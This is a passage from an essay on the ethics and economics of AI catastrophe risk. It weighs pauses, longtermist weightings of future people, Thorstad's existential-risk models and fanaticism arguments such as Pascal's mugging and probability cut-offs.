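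To break even, a year's delay must remove about two-fifths of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk. That is a large reduction to expect from a delay at an arbitrary time, but in the scenario where safety work speeds up once AGI exists, the first year of a pause removes 43% of the risk and roughly breaks even. A pause of 3.6 months does better, removing about 0.12 points of risk while doing as much harm as 0.05 points of risk would. Both results assume that the catastrophe would otherwise come soon. If it came after 2050, the pause would have to remove more of the risk to break even.

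The panel expects both greater danger and greater benefits from rapid progress. Its experts gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress by 2030 is rapid. If such a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, a year's delay would need to remove roughly 16% of the risk to meet the 0.16-point bar. If it would kill half, removing about 3% would be enough. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the benefits of very powerful AI with a risk estimate from someone who doubts that AI will become that powerful.

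The other forecasts give little support for the larger benefits in the models. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, half the rate Jones assumes, and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Forecasters expect average life satisfaction to stay close to its current 5.4 out of 10, whatever happens with AI. This is evidence against assuming that life will be twice as good, although people's ratings of their own lives may not reflect every improvement.

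### Two days or 38,000 years

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom compared speed and safety from a standpoint that counts all the people who could ever live. By his most cautious estimate, every second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies means losing more than ten trillion potential lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

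On the present-person view, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 16 months if AI would end all deaths. If a delay removed one hundredth of the 0.38% risk that superforecasters estimate, this view would justify waiting at most two days, while the 2003 reasoning would justify waiting 38,000 years.

The 2003 paper also considered people who care only about those who exist or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today could live long enough to enjoy the distant future, people with this view should treat extinction as a very important problem, but not one that overrides poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live that long, the speed of technological progress matters much more, because they have to survive until the technology arrives. The 2026 models work out this second possibility in detail.

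A commenter on the 2026 paper tried a position between the two views, in which people give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. It was at least four years in every case the commenter examined. But the calculation uses the whole 10% on waiting even if the extra time adds little safety, so it gives the longest wait people could accept within that limit rather than the wait that would be most worthwhile.

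### Objections to Bostrom's starting point

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, dreads policymakers reading the 2026 paper as advice. Bostrom counts only existing people in it and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, which Häggström calls "a kind of deniability clause". Bostrom answered similar criticism under his post by saying that he wouldn't endorse this standpoint all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. This is a reasonable defence of the models, but a weaker one of the comparison with surgery, because, as one commenter pointed out, the paper presents surgery as the appropriate analogy without adding "if only existing people matter".

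Many existing people care about more than their own survival. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, mentioned wanting one's children to have happy lives and wanting the world not to end. Bostrom replied that love for children favours a later launch but love for parents favours an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel out. This works for living relatives but not for unborn grandchildren, because the ancestors who would balance them are already dead and an early launch can't save them. Bostrom left the wish for humanity's survival to a separate analysis of existential risk.

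One critic asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Almost all of them would surely call it a catastrophe, though on the present-person view little would be wrong. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on today's citizens than on the distant future, so their behaviour is closer to the present-person view than to neutral concern for all possible people. Both can be right, because people may care a little about humanity's survival without counting future lives equally with present ones. At a risk of 0.38%, the present-person arguments for and against a short pause are so evenly balanced that even a little concern could matter.

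Other readers thought Bostrom had taken the benefits of superintelligence for granted. Medicine might extend lives without it, and then a delay would lead to fewer deaths. In Bostrom's own example, if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would now. He didn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and told commenters that progress in the field had been slow. A pause that stopped only the most dangerous systems, while medical research with existing AI continued, would also give up only part of the benefit.

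The benefits might not reach everyone, either. One commenter observed that if only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would hardly change. Others feared that whoever controlled the AI might make life worse than death for everyone else, an outcome the models leave out. On the present-person view, that possibility is a reason for caution even if extinction is very unlikely.

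Häggström's last objection is that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström would settle for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom told Kulveit that a surgeon can set out the odds and still leave the decision to the patient, and that his own analysis is likewise separate from who should decide. But humanity isn't a single patient, and Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

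## How much must the future count to restore the case?

At the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction from AI by 2100, Lifland's $3 billion programme fails the donor's test, because on present lives alone it breaks even with global health only at 0.83%. Counting future people can close that gap. The multiplier measures how much they must count. It is the total value that extinction would have to destroy for the programme to pass, divided by the value of present lives:

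multiplier = break-even probability ÷ actual probability.

At 0.38%, the multiplier is about 2.2. Present people account for 1 of that, so all future people together must count for about 1.2 times as much as everyone alive today. The table also covers cases in which the money removes less risk than Lifland assumed, which raises the break-even and increases the multiplier in proportion.

| Risk of extinction | Returns as Lifland assumed | 10 times lower | 100 times lower |
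|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (the average with 10% weight on the concerned group) | Passes on present lives alone | 3.6 | 36 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 2.2 | 22 | 220 |
| 0.12% (sceptics in the 2023 project) | 6.9 | 69 | 690 |

If returns follow a logarithmic curve, they fall 18-fold, and the multiplier is about 40 at a risk of 0.38% and 125 at 0.12%.

### How many future people is that?

Suppose 10 billion people are born each century and each counts as much as someone alive today. To reach a multiplier of 2.2, a donor would then have to care about roughly 100 years of future births. A multiplier of 22 would require 1,700 years, and a multiplier of 690 would require about 55,000 years.

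A donor can also accept a much larger future but give each person in it less weight. The estimate of 100 trillion expected future people is 12,500 times the present population. To reach a multiplier of 22, the donor would need to give a future person only 0.17% of the weight of a present one. To reach 690, the donor would need to give them only 5.5%.

These figures assume the catastrophe would happen now, but a later date matters much less to someone who also cares about the next generations. To match the Congo grant's $68 per year of life at a 0.38% risk, extinction would have to destroy about 1.2 trillion years of life. Ten billion people alive at the time, with 40 years left on average, would lose 400 billion of those years. One further generation of about 10 billion people, living as long as people do today, would account for the rest.

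The required numbers become extremely large only when the risk is tiny and the money achieves little. At the superforecasters' one-in-a-million risk of extinction by 2030, with returns 100 times lower than Lifland assumed, the multiplier is 830,000. That requires 66 times as many future people as the 100 trillion estimate.

### One future generation in Jones's model

Jones tests how a little concern for the future would change a government's budget. He supposes society also cares about one future generation, as large as the present population. He values each of these lives twice as much as the remaining life of an average 40-year-old American, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead. Adding this generation therefore triples the value at stake.

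In the baseline, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year. The break-even risk falls from 0.24% to 0.08%, because each dollar of safety spending now protects three times as much value. In the simulations, average spending rises from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best level is zero falls from 33.1% to 15.0%.

If people pay in all ten years, the break-even risk falls from 2.4% to 0.8%. Some spending is then worthwhile at Jones's baseline risk of 1%, whereas none was when only people alive today counted.

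At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05% per decade, the multiplier is about 5 on the favourable reading of Jones's costs and 48 on the less favourable one. Each future generation adds 2 to the total, so a government would have to count about two future generations on the first reading, or 24 on the second, before it spent anything.

The future would have to count for more to justify spending 1% of GDP. On the logarithmic curve, this budget removes 15% of the risk. That reduction is worth roughly $250 billion to present Americans and costs $3.1 trillion. The programme as a whole breaks even at a multiplier of 13, but its last dollar is worth spending only if the multiplier reaches 130.

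Moderate concern for the next few generations is therefore often enough to justify spending by a donor or a modest public programme. When the risk is low, a large budget is justified only if we also care about a much longer future, so the case for it depends on how long that future is likely to last and how many people are likely to live in it.

### How many people might there be?

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) starts with several ways to estimate how long humanity will last. Our species has survived natural dangers for over 200,000 years, which implies an expected future of at least 87,000 more years. Mammalian species last between 0.5 and 6 million years on average, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

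Greaves and MacAskill then consider how many people could live at once, using scenarios from Newberry's work. In the table, 10¹⁴ means 1 followed by 14 zeros, or 100 trillion. Digital minds are conscious beings that run on computers. Greaves and MacAskill count them if their moral status is at least comparable to ours.

| Where civilization spreads | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
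|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The largest scenarios contribute most of the expected number of future people. A 50% chance of no future people only halves that number, but a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes it 100 times the total for a future with 10 billion people per century for a million years. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. To avoid relying entirely on remote possibilities, they also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸, which requires only a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which excludes both space settlement and digital minds.

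They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Each $100 spent on AI safety would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the restricted one. The same money spent on mosquito nets saves 0.025 lives. Even on the restricted estimate, AI safety spending would do 40 times as much good as nets if it were 100 times less effective than they suppose. Further spending on asteroids or pandemics does less good than nets on that estimate, so their argument depends on AI if the future includes neither space settlement nor digital minds.

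Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports the assumed returns. They also point out that an AI takeover could leave a future full of digital minds. In that case, the large population figures measure how many lives could go better or worse, rather than how many would never exist.

### What if the danger never ends?

A long future requires humanity to survive every other danger as well as AI, and even small risks accumulate. In an example from *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a 0.001% chance of extinction every thousand years leaves humanity with only about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years.

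The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out what this does to the value of reducing risk. In his simplest model, each century of human life has value v, the existential risk in every century is r, and nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

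If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth almost 1,000.

Surviving this century secures v for the century itself and v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v ÷ r. Suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later risks. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

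The programme's value does not depend on r, because a higher r means more danger to remove but a shorter future to protect, and these effects exactly offset each other. Eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life. With 10 billion people per century, removing 1% of the risk is worth 100 million lives. At a 0.38% risk, the restricted estimate for the same reduction would be 3.8 billion lives, and the main estimate would be ten billion times that.

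Thorstad aims this result at people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. It also means that a low risk estimate does not weaken the longtermist case. If the risk is 0.38% rather than 20%, a programme that removes 1% of it saves 300,000 present lives in expectation instead of 16 million, but in Thorstad's model its total value is still 100 million lives. If the programme costs $3 billion, that is $30 per life whatever the risk, or $3,000 if returns are 100 times lower.

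This calculation treats AI as the only danger. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1% by 2100. If that risk recurred every century, the future would be worth 100 centuries, or about 125 times the present population. Lifland's programme would then cost about $79 per life. A multiplier of 125 is enough for every case in the two lower rows of the first table except those with returns 100 times lower. The future in Thorstad's model is therefore not astronomically valuable, but it is usually valuable enough to restore the case.

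Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find a similar effect on how patient people are. A selfish person discounts the future because they may die before they can enjoy it. Someone who cares equally about every generation of a family of constant size doesn't discount for individual deaths, because new members replace those who die. But extinction would leave no one to replace them, so that person still discounts at the rate of extinction risk. A life 100 years from now gets 99% of the weight of a present life if the risk is 1% per century, and 80% if the risk is 20%.

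Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction gives people less reason to invest in preventing it. In Thorstad's model, that is true if the investment cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, but not if it cuts the risk by a fixed fraction. A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

Thorstad also considers a future that improves. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from now, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half as much as the present century when r is 20%, but 50 times as much when r is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that distance, it is worth 4.5 times as much and nearly 50,000 times as much, respectively. Under either kind of growth, a low and constant risk strengthens the longtermist case.

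### A time of perils

The model changes if humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls to a much lower level. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries, including this one, and the risk then drops permanently to a lower level, s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth roughly

f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s) ÷ s.

The last term is the value of a safe future, and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries to reach it. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%.

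| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of death every day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to put great effort into surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

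If there is a time of perils, a low estimate of today's risk does weaken the longtermist case. When r is 0.38% instead of 20%, the 160 centuries in the table fall to 3.8, because there is less danger to remove and the safe future was already likely. The expected number of present lives saved falls only slightly more steeply. But 3.8 centuries is still 38 billion lives, while the same programme saves about 3 million people alive today in expectation.

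Thorstad doubts that the period of peril will be short and the later risk very low. Toby Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how wisdom would reduce the risk that much. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety because they gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad replies that most of the danger comes from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. He leaves open whether AI itself could end the period of peril.

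### Replies to Thorstad

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a blog post, argues that humanity faces the danger from superintelligence only once, whereas nuclear war can threaten every century. A benign superintelligence might then protect humanity from other risks. The post gives a 5–10% chance that something will secure our long-term survival, though its author calls this a subjective judgement.

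A chance of that size makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk in later centuries stays at 20%, and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01%. Surviving this century is then worth

(0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 10,000) ≈ 1,000 centuries.

That is 10 trillion people, or 1,250 times the present population, which exceeds the largest multiplier in the first table. Almost all of that total comes from the less likely possibility.

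Mathers (2025) asked for other replies in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. One reader noted that Thorstad's arguments mostly threaten the claim that future generations matter overwhelmingly more than present ones, not the weaker claim that they matter much more. Another quoted Thorstad's answer to longtermists, who often say they can accept one of his objections, take several zeros off their estimate and still have an enormous number. Thorstad asks whether the number would still be enormous if they accepted all his objections together.

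An estimate of 10²⁴ future lives is roughly 10¹⁴ times the present population. A donor who needs a multiplier of 22 could therefore discount it by a factor of roughly 4.5 trillion and still reach 22. The restricted estimate is only about 10⁴ times the present population, so the same donor could discount it by a factor of about 450.

Vasco Grilo, another reader, suspected that preventing extinction in one year mostly postpones it to the next, and knew of no model showing how such work makes lasting safety more likely. If an AI safety programme only delayed extinction by ten years, success would save about 80 billion years of life, less than a quarter of what people alive today have left, and future people would add almost nothing to the case. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies in part that advanced technology might create immense value in a short time, even if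 humanity is doomed in the end.

### Is extinction the only permanent loss?

The donor's comparison has so far counted no benefits of mosquito nets beyond the people they save. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept that future lives count fully but question whether extinction is the only disaster that permanently reduces the population.

One way to compare disasters is to divide the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost. This ratio is 1 for extinction and below 1 for a disaster from which the population recovers. Whether the population recovers depends on why people have children.

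| Model | What determines family size | After a disaster that kills half of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Ideas about the ideal family | The population stays half as large as it would have been |
| Malthusian | Limited natural resources | Survivors have more resources and more children, so the population recovers |
| Barro–Becker | Income and the cost of time spent on children | Higher wages make time off work more costly, so the population falls further |

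In their version of the Barro–Becker model, a standard economic model of modern fertility, the population partly recovers from disasters that kill less than 13% of people. Larger disasters cause a permanent population loss greater than the initial loss. The Malthusian model is the only one of the three that clearly predicts recovery, but it describes modern societies badly because birth rates have fallen as people have grown richer.

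Many disasters also destroy buildings and machines. If a war killed half the population and destroyed half the capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages and family sizes would stay the same, and the population would remain half as large.

If humanity never recovers from a disaster, the two views rank disasters similarly, because the share of the future lost matches the share of people killed. On the superforecasters' figures, the expected loss of future lives from AI catastrophes short of extinction would be about 0.18% if they killed a tenth of humanity and 0.88% if they killed half, compared with 0.38% from extinction. Longtermists would then have less reason to put extinction first.

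Saving lives could have permanent effects too. Alexandrie and Eden imagine spending $5,000 on nets to save a life and another $40,000 on capital for that person's community, so that wages don't fall. In the Barro–Becker model, this permanently raises the population by one eight-billionth. If there will be 10²⁴ future people, each $100 spent this way would add 275 billion lives. That is over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemic work, but only about a quarter of their figure for AI.

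The size of the future no longer matters in this comparison, because it multiplies the benefits of both programmes equally. Lifland's AI programme costs $37.50 ÷ p per present life saved, where p is the risk, so it matches the package's $45,000 at a risk of 0.083%. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, AI safety is the better choice. If its returns are ten times lower, the break-even risk rises to 0.83%, which is above that estimate, so the package is better.

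Alexandrie and Eden offer this package as an illustration rather than a recommendation. It works as described only if the Barro–Becker model holds forever, which they doubt, since cloning or digital minds could change how populations grow. In ranking disasters, they also assume that governments already divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each risk does equal good for present people. Governments have probably not done this for AI, which many forecasters considered neglected.

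Replying to a similar argument from Thorstad in Mathers's discussion, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that low birth rates would last. He argued that people who want large families will tend to become a larger share of the population, and that others might want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Alexandrie and Eden accept that natural selection or AI-driven growth could eventually bring back resource limits, and that the population would then recover from smaller disasters. If there is a 90% chance of that, the package's expected long-run benefit falls by 90%, and Lifland's programme matches it at a risk of about 0.008%.

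## Is it fanatical to rely on the value of the long future?

If the risk of extinction from AI is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, a donor can justify Lifland's $3 billion programme by giving all future people, as a group, slightly more weight than everyone alive today. But a donor who gives every future person full weight can use the same reasoning to justify almost anything with a tiny chance of preventing extinction. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, Greaves and MacAskill consider objections of this kind to be among the strongest against their own view.

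Philosophers call the extreme form of this reasoning fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) compares a safe option, which gives a value v for certain, with a risky one, which gives a value V with probability ε and otherwise nothing. It defines fanaticism as the view that for any v, and any ε above zero, some finite V makes the risky option better. Anyone who maximises expected value must accept this if value has no upper limit, because V only has to be larger than v ÷ ε.

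Wilkinson's main example is a choice between giving $2,000 to one of two charities. The first would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The second would study how to run conscious minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. This research has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible, and it has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

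The definition of fanaticism applies to every probability above zero, so someone who acts on a one-in-a-million chance but would refuse a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, however large the prize, is not a fanatic.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known illustration is Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times the money the next day. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance that the mugger will keep this promise at about 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, but Pascal still refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to pay such a large sum.

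The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any number of extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers, and would keep any promise he made, at one in 10 quadrillion (a 1 followed by 16 zeros). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange, an expected gain of 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

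Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to give every promise of magic the same probability, even though his confidence fell as the offer of money grew. The mugger can therefore raise the prize until the deal looks good.

Pascal himself would get the extra days, so this mugging would also work on someone who cares only about people alive today. The prize can be enormous even if humanity doesn't have a long future. Wilkinson notes that expected value can lead to fanaticism under many theories of what is good, including some person-affecting ones.

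*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour) replaces the mugger's magic with research on existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger says the brewery that makes the descendant's beer is also developing a vaccine but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so the descendant must buy the stranger a pint. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance, or one in a quadrillion together. But if humanity survived until the Earth became uninhabitable, ten quadrillion more people could live, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

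### What critics mean by the comparison

People who compare longtermism to Pascal's mugging may be making different complaints. One is that the probability of making a difference is too small to act on. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) sets out several versions of this argument and rejects them. Tarsney (2023) finds that longtermism looks robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs", but these critics object to relying on such probabilities.

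Another objection is that the value of the future outweighs every other concern, even when the probabilities are not tiny. Shulman and Thornley raise it in arguing that the longtermist case would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

The remaining complaint is that the numbers are made up. Harford says this about estimates of AI risk. Tarsney examines a related worry, that effects on the far future may be nearly impossible to predict. This problem can arise at any probability, because an invented estimate of 10% deserves no more trust than an invented estimate of one in a million.

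### How small are the probabilities in AI safety?

For AI, we need to separate the chance that a catastrophe happens, the chance that safety work as a whole prevents it, and the chance that one person's share of that work makes the difference.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, and all safety work combined can prevent a tenth of it. The whole effort then has a 0.038% chance of preventing extinction, or about 1 in 2,600. If 10,000 people share the work equally, each has about a 1 in 26 million chance of preventing it. The tenth and the 10,000 are only illustrations. If the work could prevent just a hundredth of the risk, the chances would fall to about 1 in 26,000 for the whole effort and 1 in 260 million for each person.

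The whole effort will most likely make no difference to whether humanity survives, mainly because extinction from AI is unlikely in the first place, according to superforecasters. Similarly, a household's fire insurance pays nothing in most years.

People accept odds of around 1 in 26 million elsewhere, even though such a chance sounds negligible. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk to voting. Suppose 260 million people vote, and one candidate's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55%. There are then 26 million possible vote totals, and one more vote would decide the election only if the result was an exact tie. The chance of that is 1 in 26 million, the same as the worker's. It would be far lower in a less close election.

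The comparison with voting has limits. We know how a single vote could decide an election, but nobody knows whether one more safety researcher could prevent extinction. Dividing the effort's chance of success equally among the people involved also hides large differences between them, since a few may contribute a great deal and most hardly anything. Many people also vote out of duty, without thinking that their vote will decide anything.

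At odds of 1 in 26 million, each worker still saves about 300 people alive today in expectation, because 8 billion lives are at stake. The worker's odds are the same whether or not future people count. Anyone who thinks those odds are too small to act on must therefore also reject the case for this work based on people alive today.

Our intuitions about small risks are a poor guide here. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people treated a 1% risk as zero. They considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, or refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. It is therefore unsurprising that a 0.38% chance feels negligible.

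### Should we ignore probabilities below a cut-off?

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Kosonen describes specific cut-offs that others have since proposed. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore it. The philosopher Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which he thought would worry nobody. The philosopher Bradley Monton uses about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row, and accepts that others may reasonably use a different number.

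The table applies these cut-offs to AI safety at a risk of 0.38% and to the two muggings. The $3 billion programme removes 1% of the risk, as Lifland assumed, and the $10,000 donation pays for a proportional share of the programme.

| Chance that... | Probability | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 1 in 260 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| All safety work prevents it | 1 in 2,600 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
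| The $3 billion programme prevents it | 1 in 26,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| One of 10,000 workers prevents it | 1 in 26 million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| A $10,000 donation prevents it | 1 in 8 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Balfour's pint saves humanity | 1 in 1 quadrillion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

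Buffon's cut-off is too high for most purposes. A chance of 1 in 10,000 each day adds up to about 3.6% over a year, so a man who ignored it every day would never buy life insurance. Monton's is so low that the descendant still has to take the pint seriously. With a cut-off of one in a trillion, we would count the chances in the worker and donor cases and ignore those in both mugger cases, but the only reason to choose that number is that it gives this result.

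We can also use the cut-offs to work out how low the risk must be for the objection about small odds to apply to AI safety as a whole. If the work can prevent a tenth of the risk, its chance of success is below Buffon's cut-off when the risk is under 0.1%, and below Condorcet's when the risk is under about 0.007%. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, so under either cut-off we would ignore even the combined effort if its benefits ended in 2030. With a cut-off of one in a trillion, we would ignore the whole effort only if the risk were below 1 in 100 billion, and one worker's share only if the risk were below 1 in 10 million.

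The charge of fanaticism is stronger against asteroid detection. Kosonen puts the remaining chance of extinction from a large asteroid in the next 100 years at 1 in 15 billion. Spending $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids would reduce that risk by perhaps 5%, or 1 in 300 billion. A $10,000 donor's share of that reduction is 1 in 33,000 trillion, which is small enough that even Monton would ignore it.

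### Does the test apply to the group or to the person?

Suppose 300,000 people each give $10,000 to the $3 billion programme. Under Condorcet's cut-off, each of them should ignore the chance of success. But if a single foundation paid for the same programme, the chance would be 1 in 26,000 and the foundation should count it. The money and the effect on the world are the same in both cases.

Kosonen argues that people should sometimes consider what their group can achieve. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* gives her example of an asteroid heading for Earth, against which humanity has many cheap defences that are each very unlikely to work. Suppose a million people each control an interceptor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. If everyone launches, the chance that at least one interceptor works is over 99.99%. But if everyone ignores chances below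 1 in 10,000, nobody launches and everyone dies.

A commenter on the summary objected that someone who judges actions by their consequences has no reason to care how likely a group is to make a difference. On this view, a person can't decide what others do, so their options differ only in what they might change. The commenter considered two ways around this. One is to follow rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. The other is evidential decision theory, which lets people treat their own choice as evidence about what similar people will choose. The commenter doubted that either would help enough, unless a vast universe contains many people whose choices are linked to ours.

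The objection is good, but it doesn't support an individual cut-off. Someone who multiplies each interceptor's small chance by the lives at stake will launch, without appealing to the group. The problem in the asteroid case comes from rounding the small chance down to zero.

Pruss (2022) favours trimming unlikely extremes when judging whole policies instead of single choices, because small chances add up when people face them repeatedly. If someone gives $10,000 to AI safety every year for 40 years, their chance of preventing extinction rises from 1 in 8 billion to about 1 in 200 million. That is still far below Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs, so judging a donor's lifetime policy helps less than judging the group.

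Monton defends ignoring small probabilities by arguing that we only live once, so we don't make enough decisions for very long shots to succeed. Wilkinson answers that what happens to the world depends on the choices of countless people, and that across enough choices even extreme long shots would eventually succeed.

That reply fails when the combined chance is tiny too. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers humanity the same bet every 50 years for a billion years. If a coin lands heads, he creates an astronomical number of happy planets, but each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers agony for the next 50 years. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly never land heads in all that time. If Satan promises enough planets, someone who maximises expected value still accepts every time. The combined chance is much larger in AI safety, where pooling 10,000 people's work raises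 it from 1 in 26 million to 1 in 2,600.

### Other problems with cut-offs

The result of a cut-off can also depend on how we describe an event. Extinction from AI by 2100 has a probability of 0.38%, but extinction on any particular day has a probability of only about 1 in 7 million. Someone using Buffon's cut-off could ignore the risk on each day and so ignore the whole risk. Kosonen sees no obvious way to choose the right level of detail.

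A simple cut-off also implies that taking a very small chance of saving a life is no better than doing nothing, even when we would give up nothing by taking it. This is plainly wrong. We could use small probabilities to break ties, but Kosonen says this leads to similar mistakes in more complicated cases.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that we may ignore small probabilities because we can't calculate them exactly. He says a rule that lets us ignore events with zero probability must allow a margin of error, so it must also let us ignore events with probabilities slightly above zero. Wilkinson replies that the new limit would need its own margin of error, and so would the next one, until we could ignore any event, however probable.

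Kosonen thinks a more plausible method is tail discounting, which ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores the unlikely extremes at both ends. Extinction would probably not be at either end, because a future full of suffering would be worse, a flourishing one would be better, and neither is very unlikely. Tail discounting would therefore count extinction even if its probability were tiny. But if we instead rank the differences an action might make, preventing extinction is one of the largest, so the method would ignore it for a single donor. We would then have to decide again whether to judge the donor or the group.

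Ignoring unlikely outcomes would also remove the largest estimates of the future population, which depend on space settlement or digital minds. Kosonen finds that this makes little difference to the case for AI safety. Using Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about the risk and how much spending can reduce it, she calculates that AI safety does more good than mosquito nets if we expect more than 25 billion future people. She expects about 12 trillion even if humanity stays on Earth, provided it lasts another 87,000 years.

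### What does it cost to reject fanaticism?

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to compare risky options has at least one unattractive feature. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further ticket gives ten times as many years, with a probability 0.1% lower. Each exchange looks like a good deal. The person makes 50,000 exchanges and dies that night, holding a ticket that had a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹ of giving 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years.

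There are three ways to respond. On a reckless theory, every exchange is worth making, which is roughly what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. On a timid theory, at least one exchange is not worth making, however large the prize becomes and even though the probability hardly falls. The third response is that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first, so "better than" is not transitive.

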